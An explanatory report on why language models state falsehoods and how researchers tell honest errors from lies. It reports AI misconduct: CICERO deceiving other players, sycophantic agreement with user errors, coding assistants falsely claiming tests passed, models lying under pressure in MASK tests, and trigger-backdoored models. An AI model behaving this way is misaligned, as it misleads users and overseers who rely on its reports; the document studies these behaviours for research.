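# Honest errors in language models: why they state falsehoods without intent, and whether the errors can be eliminated

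## How does a language model come to state a falsehood?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write software and draft legal or scientific papers. Much of the output is true, but some is false, and the false parts usually read as fluently and confidently as the rest. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. They can arise from the program's ordinary operation, without any aim to mislead, whereas deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief in someone as a means to some end.

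Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. The abbreviation's real meanings include the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership organisation for film and television workers, and the PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing many genomes that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Building pangenome graphs*.

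### One token at a time

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token at random in accordance with these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. Once "all" is in place, the candidates for the next position are "the" at 0.77, "your" at 0.17, and a couple of unlikely others. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general the probability of a text of n tokens is a product of this kind:

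p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". (Many systems have a setting, the temperature, that makes the draw more or less adventurous. At one extreme the program simply takes the likeliest token every time.)

The program answers a question by running the same loop, starting with the text of the question. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the token "Charles" gets a high probability, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and many pages about Darwin. After "Charles", the token "Darwin" gets a high probability too. The program continues until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. It never compares the sentence it is producing with a record of facts. It also treats its own earlier output the same way as the user's words, as text that later tokens have to fit.

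This process makes the PGGB answers less surprising. Suppose a response so far reads "PGGB stands for". Capitalised words with matching initials usually follow such a phrase, so the model gives them most of the probability. If "Perfect" comes first, the next word should begin with G, and "Guard" fits. Each step can be a reasonable prediction even if no Perfect Guard Group Buy exists. This account is inferred from how the loop works, not from a record of the actual probabilities. Claude's answer fits it less well because the words of its "Income Fund" do not have the initials P, G, G and B, though they do have the form of an entry in a directory of funds, including the stock exchange.

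### Two stages of training, and where truth comes into them

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 independent experts.

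At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then checks which token actually comes next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable next time. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.82 for a token given a probability of 0.44, and 4.6 for one given only 0.01. This calculation doesn't take into account whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the sentences carry no labels marking them true or false, and that the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. Training therefore adjusts the parameters in the same way for a line from a quack's website as for a line from an encyclopaedia.

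A model learns many truths this way. Predicting the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf" requires something that works like knowledge of who wrote the book. But the penalty favours "Virginia Woolf" because that name is in the text, and it would favour a wrong name just as strongly if the text had that instead. Removing such errors from the text would help but would not be enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained on wholly true text can be under statistical pressure to produce some falsehoods.

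Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. One part of post-training, instruction tuning, trains the model on example requests with good responses. The model is still predicting tokens, and the training program rewards it for reproducing the example response, so the truth of what it learns depends on whoever wrote the examples.

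The next stage is preference training. People, or another model, compare two candidate responses to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred one more probable and the other less so. Jurafsky and Martin give some pairs adapted from a real dataset. For "What is malaria?", the preferred response quotes a correct definition and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is". For a question about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred response falsely claims that in the US all processed foods that come in a bottle are "smoothies". It was preferred because the alternative was a bare "Yes". Jurafsky and Martin remark that such data seem to help anyway, provided the chosen response is better than the rejected one. The model is therefore trained on which of two texts was preferred, and the preferred text is often, but not always, the more truthful one.

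The last part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes closest to checking the model's answers against the facts. The model attempts problems, chiefly in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can test, and correct answers earn a reward. But the program tests only answers to the training problems, and only during training, so it never checks the answer about PGGB. Some of these rewards also depend only on the form of the response. One prompt in Jurafsky and Martin's selection asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda, and a response passes the test if it contains any one of the phrases "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe".

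Post-training still reduces falsehoods substantially, according to Kalai and colleagues, who attribute part of what remains to the way developers score their models. Developers can also connect a model to a search engine, which adds relevant documents to the text from which the model predicts. But the model still produces its answer through the same loop, and the answer may depart from the documents.

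Words such as "learn", "know" and "guess" are hard to avoid here. Jurafsky and Martin use them too, but warn that they are shorthand and can suggest a kind of agency that a language model does not have.

### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions of hallucination vary, but a workable one is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported and that a model presents as fact. This excludes gibberish, which is not plausible. It also excludes short stories that the user asked for and guesses that the model labels as guesses, because neither is presented as fact.

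The meaning of "hallucination" has changed considerably. In computer vision it was once a favourable term for adding plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its later use in work on language. Researchers in machine translation used it for output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers in automatic summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean fluent content that is wrong about the world.

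"Hallucination" has become the usual term, though not everyone likes it. In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) explicitly contrasts this with the term's use for language models, and a chatbot that invents the name of a fund is not misperceiving anything. Some therefore prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for when certain patients with memory disorders fill a gap with an invented recollection and believe it is real. This term fits better because it describes filling a gap with something plausible, without any wish to mislead, but it still borrows from the human mind. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects to "hallucination" for the same reason, and also because it makes plain errors sound like quirks. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit",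 in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for truth.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes a more important distinction between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. The PGGB answers are factuality hallucinations. In Cossio's example of a faithfulness hallucination, a model summarizes an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but writes that the agency rejected it.

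That summary is both unfaithful to its source and false, but a response can have one fault without the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It responds that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. This is true, but it is a hallucination when judged against the supplied passage. Conversely, a model that accurately summarises a mistaken article produces a summary that is faithful to its source but false.

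Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by stating in advance what counts as the reference (a document, a database, the real world) and which source wins when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. This is sensible because a report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little unless readers know what the outputs were compared with. Their definition is narrower than the one above because a claim they class as "unknown" does not count as a hallucination by itself. In another of their examples, a model makes such a claim when it gives the fictional country of Freedonia a population of two million. The definition above includes unsupported statements because a reader who thought that figure was documented would still be misinformed.

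Image and video generators also depict things wrongly. OpenAI's video generator Sora produced a clip of Scotland's Glenfinnan Viaduct with two railway tracks, but the real viaduct has one. Theories and measurements of such errors deal mostly with text, as does the rest of this report.

### Calibration and abstention

If a model works with probabilities, one way to judge them is by their calibration, which is how closely stated or implied probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, about 20 per cent of the days given a 20 per cent chance, and so on for every other figure. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone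 decide which days to take an umbrella.

How well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy can be judged from the probabilities it computes or from the confidence its prose conveys, and the two can differ. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that preceded their journal article, reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its success rate well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning. Jurafsky and Martin note that models use words like "definitely" in their prose even when the answer is wrong.

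Even a well-calibrated model can state falsehoods. When asked for the birthday of someone whose date of birth appeared nowhere in its training data, it will assign each date a probability of about 1/365. If the response has to be a date, the sampling loop must pick one, and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees a definite day and month, with no sign that the other 364 dates were equally probable.

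A model can avoid stating a falsehood by abstaining, which means declining to give a definite answer, for example by responding "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues tried the birthday question on DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025. They asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told the model to respond with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn, and abstaining would have been correct each time.

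Knowing when to abstain is a separate skill from answering correctly. A program that responds "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood but is worthless, so a useful model has to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. This may be easier for a weaker model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that knows some has to estimate how reliable its knowledge is.

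## What separates an honest error from a lie?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, so at least two were wrong. If a person did this, whether they had lied would depend on what they believed and what they were trying to bring about. It isn't obvious that a language model believes or tries anything.

### Lying, deceiving and being mistaken

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that lying means stating to another person something you believe is false, with the intention that they believe it is true. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believed it was false.

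A person can deceive someone without saying anything false, or anything at all. For example, someone who wants to catch a thief can pack a bag to make the thief believe they are leaving on holiday. Under the traditional definition, a deceiver must succeed in intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and must know or believe that it is false. For machines, it is convenient to count failed attempts as well, because what matters is how a system tends to behave.

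Belief, truth and aim can come apart in several ways, as these cases from the encyclopedia show.

| Case | Does the speaker believe it? | Is it true? | Does the speaker aim to mislead? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steffi tells Paul there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She is mistaken. | Yes | No | No | Honest error |
| Sophie tells Nicole she got no homework today, though she did. | No | No | Yes | Lie |
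| In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner sends his captors to a cemetery to keep them from his comrade, who happens to be hiding there. | No | Yes | Yes | Lie, but the captors end up with a true belief |
| John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She replies that he has been ill for two weeks. He has, and she had a date with him last night. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attempt to deceive, without a lie |
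| A frightened witness gives false testimony that he doesn't expect or want anyone to believe. | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Michael has no idea what state a bridge is in, but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. It is dangerous. | No view either way | No | He wants her to believe it, whatever the truth | Disputed |

Four of the six statements are false, and the verdicts on those four range from an innocent mistake to a plain lie. Being false is therefore not enough to make a statement a lie.

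The cases of the witness and Michael matter most for language models. Philosophers who think a lie requires an intention to deceive must conclude that the witness isn't lying. Thomas Carson concludes that the witness is lying, because he vouches for something he doesn't believe. Carson also holds that speakers can lie without thinking a statement false, as long as they don't believe it or think it probably false. Seana Shiffrin likewise holds that people lie when they flatly assert a claim without having a view on whether it is true. By that standard, someone who picks a birthday at random and states it as known is lying, though the traditional standard would treat this as only a guess.

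An honest error is a false statement that the speaker does not represent as false and does not make in order to mislead. A system can represent something without having beliefs, as a map represents a road, so this definition can apply to machines whether or not they believe anything.

### Definitions that do without a mind

Some researchers keep the philosophers' definitions but replace the mental terms with tests of behaviour. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt did this formally in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Roughly, in their framework an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an effect if it acts in order to bring that effect about, which means it would have been content to do something else had the effect been guaranteed. Deception is intentionally causing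 another agent to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold.

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a certain kettle never leaks, but the same program acts as though the kettle does leak when it manages the stock, ordering extra seals for it. If the program also omits the claim when customers already believe it, then the claim's purpose was to make customers believe it. An observer could establish all this without deciding whether the program has an inner life.

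Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, use a looser test, defining deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They argue that nobody can say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, and that for managing risk it is enough to ask whether a system's regular behaviour would count as deceptive in a human.

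Their best example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and conquest. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to defend it if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before it made the promise. Another of their examples is weaker. After CICERO broke down for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have won the player's trust. But human players make excuses like this, and a program that had learned to write like them could produce one without any plan.

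Other definitions of deception draw the boundary elsewhere. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), which shares its main title with Park's paper, reserves the word for cases where false beliefs secure an outcome that benefits the system. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) counts behaviour as deceptive if it reliably misleads others, regardless of cause, and includes an inaccurate learned picture of the world among the possible causes. On that definition, an honest error that occurs regularly enough is deception. This may suit a safety standard, which has to deal with harm whatever produced it, but it removes the distinction between Steffi and Sophie.

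Park and colleagues set accidental falsehoods aside and treat chatbots' confabulations as a separate problem, but their definition of deception does not easily exclude them. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, which is an outcome other than the truth, so every falsehood a base model produces already meets half of the definition. Only the word "systematic" excludes the PGGB answers, in which three chatbots gave three unrelated meanings and pushed nobody toward any particular false belief.

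### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) classifies the model's falsehoods as bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than as errors or lies. For Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts, or their own beliefs about them, and so has to keep track of the truth, while a bullshitter does not. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. On Frankfurt's account, the politician is hiding this lack of concern.

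Hicks and his co-authors distinguish "hard" bullshit, which includes an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design directs them at producing convincing text, which need not be accurate. ChatGPT's many true answers don't undermine this argument, because a good human bullshitter also says plenty of true things. They are more tentative about whether it produces the hard kind, which requires treating the program's function of seeming like a normal conversation partner as something close to an intention.

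Fisher doubts that the concept of bullshit transfers so easily to language models. If indifference is a state of mind, a mindless program can't be in it. If it is merely the absence of any attitude, stones are indifferent too, yet they don't bullshit. Treating the program as a speaker is also a problem, because saying something normally takes an intention to say it. Stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" haven't greeted anyone. Fisher instead defines bullshit by how the model produces its answer, so that a model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a claim it has not first assessed for truth or falsity.

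On this version, whether a model bullshits depends on how it is built. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it told a cheerful story with photographers, laughter and a soaked but good-natured Major. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of any such incident. Fisher had the impression that ChatGPT had begun checking its possible outputs. Two conversations can't establish that, since token sampling varies between runs, but they illustrate how the answers of a model that checks its outputs would differ from those of one that doesn't.

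The philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that the charge of bullshit covers too much. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out their reasons. Developers fine-tune models for correctness, so it is misleading to call the results wholly indifferent to truth. Comparing a model to a human bullshitter also assumes that the model could care about truth, which is contentious. And if indifference makes an output bullshit, every output is bullshit, including the good ones. Wyatt contrasts a list from ChatGPT of five philosophy articles that don't exist with a critical report from Claude that finds real flaws in a draft paper. Only the list is bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan would therefore judge the output rather than the process that produced it. Wyatt builds on this to define an assertion offered to help an inquiry as bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

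Wyatt concedes that a more sophisticated account of the process might answer some of these objections. His preferred definition fits ordinary usage well, but it can't separate an error from a lie, because a careful expert's honest mistake may help an inquiry as little as a fabrication does. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) would drop "bullshit" along with "hallucination" and "confabulation". They argue that none of these comparisons with the human mind helps explain the mistakes, and that accuracy is one aim of fine-tuning.

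Much of this dispute is about where the indifference to truth lies. It is easy to find in pretraining and harder to find in later training that rewards correct solutions. Even with such rewards, a model may have a reliable basis for one answer and none for the next. "Bullshit" therefore describes the birthday guesses better than a model's whole output, and it fits current models less well than it fit the ChatGPT of 2023.

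### Three hard cases

Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, but many people believe it does, and language models have often repeated the myth. A person who passes it on is honestly mistaken. Park and colleagues count the models' repetition of it as deception, because training rewarded the models for resembling human writing. That stretches the word too far, since by the same reasoning a student who learned the myth from a textbook, and got marks for reproducing the textbook, would be deceiving people.

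Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models give more inaccurate answers to users who appear less educated. If a model gives one user the correct answer and another a myth, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Nor does the model pass the behavioural test of believing the myth, since it doesn't consistently act as though the myth were true. But this doesn't mean the model is trying to mislead the second user. The training data contains different text for different readers, and the model may simply be following that pattern.

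Agreeing with a user's mistake comes closer to deception. Imagine a model that names Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but agrees when a user insists that the capital is Sydney. In a person this would be flattery, and a lie if the person knew better. Park and colleagues call it sycophantic deception, and their definition fits this case well because the answer follows the user's opinion instead of the facts. Training on human preferences is an obvious possible cause, since people tend to like being agreed with. The case could also fit the account given by Hicks and his co-authors, since the answer is chosen for how it will be received.

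A model that agrees with a user's false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital may still be making an honest error. People sometimes sincerely change their minds when a companion sounds confident, and the user's claim is part of the text from which the model predicts. One test would be to ask the model, later in the same conversation, where to send a letter to the Australian parliament. If it gives an address in Canberra, the earlier agreement was insincere. An address in Sydney would suggest that the user's error had spread to the information the model was using.

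The last case is a claim to have done a check that never happened, such as a coding assistant's report that it ran the tests and they all passed. Gaps in the training data don't explain this claim, because it is about the model's own actions, and the text in front of the model often includes a record of those actions with no test run in it. A person in this position could hardly make the claim by mistake. A model might, because it predicts likely text, and reports of finished programming work often say that the tests passed. It can therefore produce that sentence even when no tests were run.

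A false claim to have tested code looks very much like Frankfurt's original concept of bullshit, because the assistant misrepresents its own work, presenting itself as having taken care when it took none. One such claim isn't enough to show whether the assistant is also deceptive on a behavioural definition. Signs of deception would be that the claim becomes more frequent when a user is about to inspect the work, or that the assistant quietly avoids relying on the code instead of treating it as tested. If neither sign appears, the assistant may have added the claim automatically, but it is just as dangerous to someone who installs the code.

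Intent is easier to identify when an experimenter supplies it than in ordinary use, where no one states the model's goal. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucination as unintentional and lying as knowingly stating a falsehood to serve another objective. Its experiments produce lies by instructing a model to lie or giving it a goal that rewards lying.

### What developers ask of their models

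In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. This covers white lies and false impressions created with true statements, so Mary's answer about her ex-boyfriend would break the rule. Anthropic doesn't make honesty an absolute constraint, but treats it as close to one. The rule applies to sincere assertions, so Claude can still write a one-sided essay or play a character when a user asks. Anthropic also wants Claude to convey its confidence accurately and to be honest about what it did and didn't do, which applies directly to the unperformed check.

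OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should by default not mislead users, either by intentionally stating untruths or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Under separate guidance on uncertainty, no answer was better than a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer was better than a confident wrong one.

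Both companies thus have one norm against lying and another against overconfidence. The norm against lying relies on words like "intentionally", which are hard to apply to a machine. A model that guesses a birthday in good faith, if a model can have good faith, doesn't violate that norm, but it does violate the norm against overconfidence if it states the guess as though it knew the answer. An outsider can check for overconfidence without a theory of machine intention, by comparing how sure the model's answers sound with how often they are right. Such measurements are needed because the documents state only what the companies want, not whether training achieves it.

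### Why the label matters

Errors and deception call for different remedies. A model that lacks a fact may do better with a reliable document to answer from, or with training to abstain. Neither would help if the model already represents the fact but says something else because that serves a goal, and more knowledge might even make its falsehoods more convincing. Developers would instead have to find the goal, remove whatever rewards it, and watch for its return. Conversely, if a model gets a birthday wrong because it never learned the date, searching it for a hidden plan wastes effort.

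Some falsehoods are neither honest errors nor lies. Suppose a developer scores a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". When a user asks for someone's birthday, naming a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns, so training under this score would favour guessing. If the model gives the date a probability of 1/365, it rates its own statement as almost certainly false. But the score doesn't reward the user being wrong about the birthday, because a correct guess would have earned the full point.

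The guess does mislead the user about whether the model knows the date. DeepSeek-V3 was told to give a date only if it knew one, so each of its three answers implied that it knew, which was also false. On the traditional definition this isn't a lie, since no one meant Kalai's age or birthday to be misunderstood. Carson and Shiffrin would call it a lie in a human speaker. Park and colleagues could call it deception if it happened regularly, with the score as the outcome sought other than truth, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater would call it a textbook case of bullshit. It is easier to agree on the remedy, which is for developers to stop rewarding guesses, since they can't supply every birthday.

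## Can tests show whether a model was mistaken or deceiving?

A false answer alone doesn't show whether the model was mistaken or deceiving. An investigator also needs some idea of what the model took to be true when it answered. The usual approach is to ask the model the same question twice, once when it has no reason to answer falsely and once when it does, and compare the answers.

### Asking twice

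Suppose an experimenter asks a model directly whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.) In a separate conversation, the experimenter then asks the model for a text in which a false figure would be useful, such as a press statement for a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty. Either answer, or both, could be false.

| Asked plainly | Asked under pressure | Reading |
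|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | Honest error |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | Lie that happens to be true, like that of Sartre's prisoner |
| Different answers on different attempts | Either | No settled belief, so no verdict |

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a test with 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six forms of pressure in the test. Some prompts ask the model to invent statistics, write disinformation or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Others make a fact inconvenient, either a well-known one or one supplied privately in the model's instructions. The rest ask the model to stand by a falsehood it has already told.

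In MASK, Ren and colleagues put the neutral question to the model three times, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. Another language model then classifies each answer by the position it takes, if any, and a program compares the positions. They do not count a lie if the tested model evades the question under pressure or its neutral answers conflict. They also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4 per cent of cases.

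They tested 30 models. Among the ten for which they list exact rates, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages are out of date. The more lasting result is that models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (a correlation of −0.60), so a test of factual accuracy alone would have made them look more trustworthy.

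Ren and colleagues adopt the traditional definition of lying, but their test measures only whether a statement contradicts the model's belief, not whether the model intends anyone to accept it. They tried to account for intent by choosing examples, such as grant proposals, that could plausibly mislead a reader. As a further check, they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its previous statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the test's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This gives the labels some support, although the replies come from the same model whose honesty is in question.

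DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Because these answers conflict, MASK would not classify them as honest or deceptive. This seems right, since the model had no date to hide. But the method therefore works only when a model answers consistently, and many hallucinations are answers to questions that it answers inconsistently.

### Belief and commitment

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) ask the model to give two ratings with each answer, both on a ten-step scale. Belief is how likely the answer is to be correct, and commitment is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. An honest speaker's two ratings should roughly agree, but a liar might firmly defend a claim while thinking it false.

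The two ratings did differ in this way when the experimenters told three models to give false answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average belief in their deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, while their average commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. Demanding maximum certainty raised commitment further and hardly changed belief. In one set of scenarios, Qwen3-32B's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

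Nobody asked the models for a falsehood on 334 items from MASK, but another model that read their reasoning and answers still flagged between 8 and 28 per cent of responses as deceptive, depending on the model tested and the prompt. (These rates aren't comparable with those of 2025, which came from comparing two answers.) For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, commitment exceeded belief on average in the flagged responses but not in the unflagged ones. The difference in belief between flagged and unflagged responses persisted when the experimenters showed the same answers to the same model in a fresh conversation. On the MASK items, a flagged response received a lower belief rating than an unflagged one about 86 per cent of the time for Qwen and 83 per cent for GLM, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

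Belief ratings alone don't prove either deception or an ordinary mistake, though. A model that merely guessed a birthday could also rate its answer as unlikely to be right. Asad and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87, so by their own ratings they were honestly mistaken, even though their training was deliberately designed to make them wrong.

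A transcript alone may not show whether a model was deceiving or mistaken. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates long consulting projects in which one model reports to another, and an auditor model then reads the whole record for signs of deception. The auditor can notice when the consultant's story changes between tasks. But nobody asks the consultant, outside the project, what it takes to be true, so a market figure it knowingly invented may look the same as one it misremembered.

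### Lies on instruction

Huan and colleagues define rates for both kinds of falsehood. They add up the probabilities that a model gives to all the correct answers to a question, call the total P(truth), and write:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

Here "lying intent" means a prompt that requests or rewards a lie. These definitions are easy to compute, but the second counts every wrong answer given under such a prompt as a lie. If a model got half the questions wrong with or without a reason to lie, its measured rate of lying would be 50 per cent, even though the incentive had no effect. Huan and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their main experiments by using only questions on which the model hallucinates less than 10 per cent of the time and lies more than 90 per cent of the time when told to.

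The experimenters then looked for the parts of the model that produce the lies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the experimenters set the output of just 12 heads to zero, the rate of lying fell to about the rate of hallucination. In one example, asked for an untruthful answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads switched off it described the founder of Amazon.

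If lies and hallucinations came from the same process, removing these heads should have reduced both or neither. Huan and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity during true answers, hallucinations and lies, and found that hallucinations were generally closer to true answers than lies were. This fits the idea that a hallucination is an ordinary attempt to answer that goes wrong. But only the prompts for lies contained a request to lie, which may explain part of the difference. A model that deceived without being told to might not show the same pattern.

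### A default of not answering

Other experiments examine what happens inside models before an honest error. Their central finding is that some models have an internal signal of whether they recognise the subject they have to discuss.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, with only a few active at a time. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

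The researchers altered these features to test whether they affect the answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, after the model had originally declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

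Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining to answer is the default. When a user asks a question, features that represent being unable to answer are active unless features that respond to familiar names suppress them. "Michael Jordan" triggers this suppression, so the model answers that he plays basketball. The model says it can't tell when asked about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name that doesn't trigger the suppression. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

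The same pathway may also fail without anyone's interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal to answer, even though the model couldn't recall a suitable title. The model then had to give some answer. This explanation doesn't require the model to have had a goal that misleading the user would serve.

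In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, the most detailed study so far, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from five families a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before the first token of each response, they took the model's highest score for any token that would begin a real answer and subtracted its highest score for any token that would begin an "I don't know". A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6 per cent of cases.

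The number was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them to some extent, but it was still positive for more than a quarter of them on average. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable valve to each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks. They trained the valves to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing all the valves towards open in one run and towards closed in another. The components that mattered were those whose valves resisted the push, about 5 per cent of the total in a typical model. Those that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome.

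Moderately amplifying the abstaining components cut wrongly attempted answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32 to 41.5 per cent of answerable ones. Amplifying the answering components did the opposite. Removing the abstaining components made models answer more often, as expected. Removing the answering components did too, because they also help models tell the two kinds of question apart, and models lost much of that ability without them.

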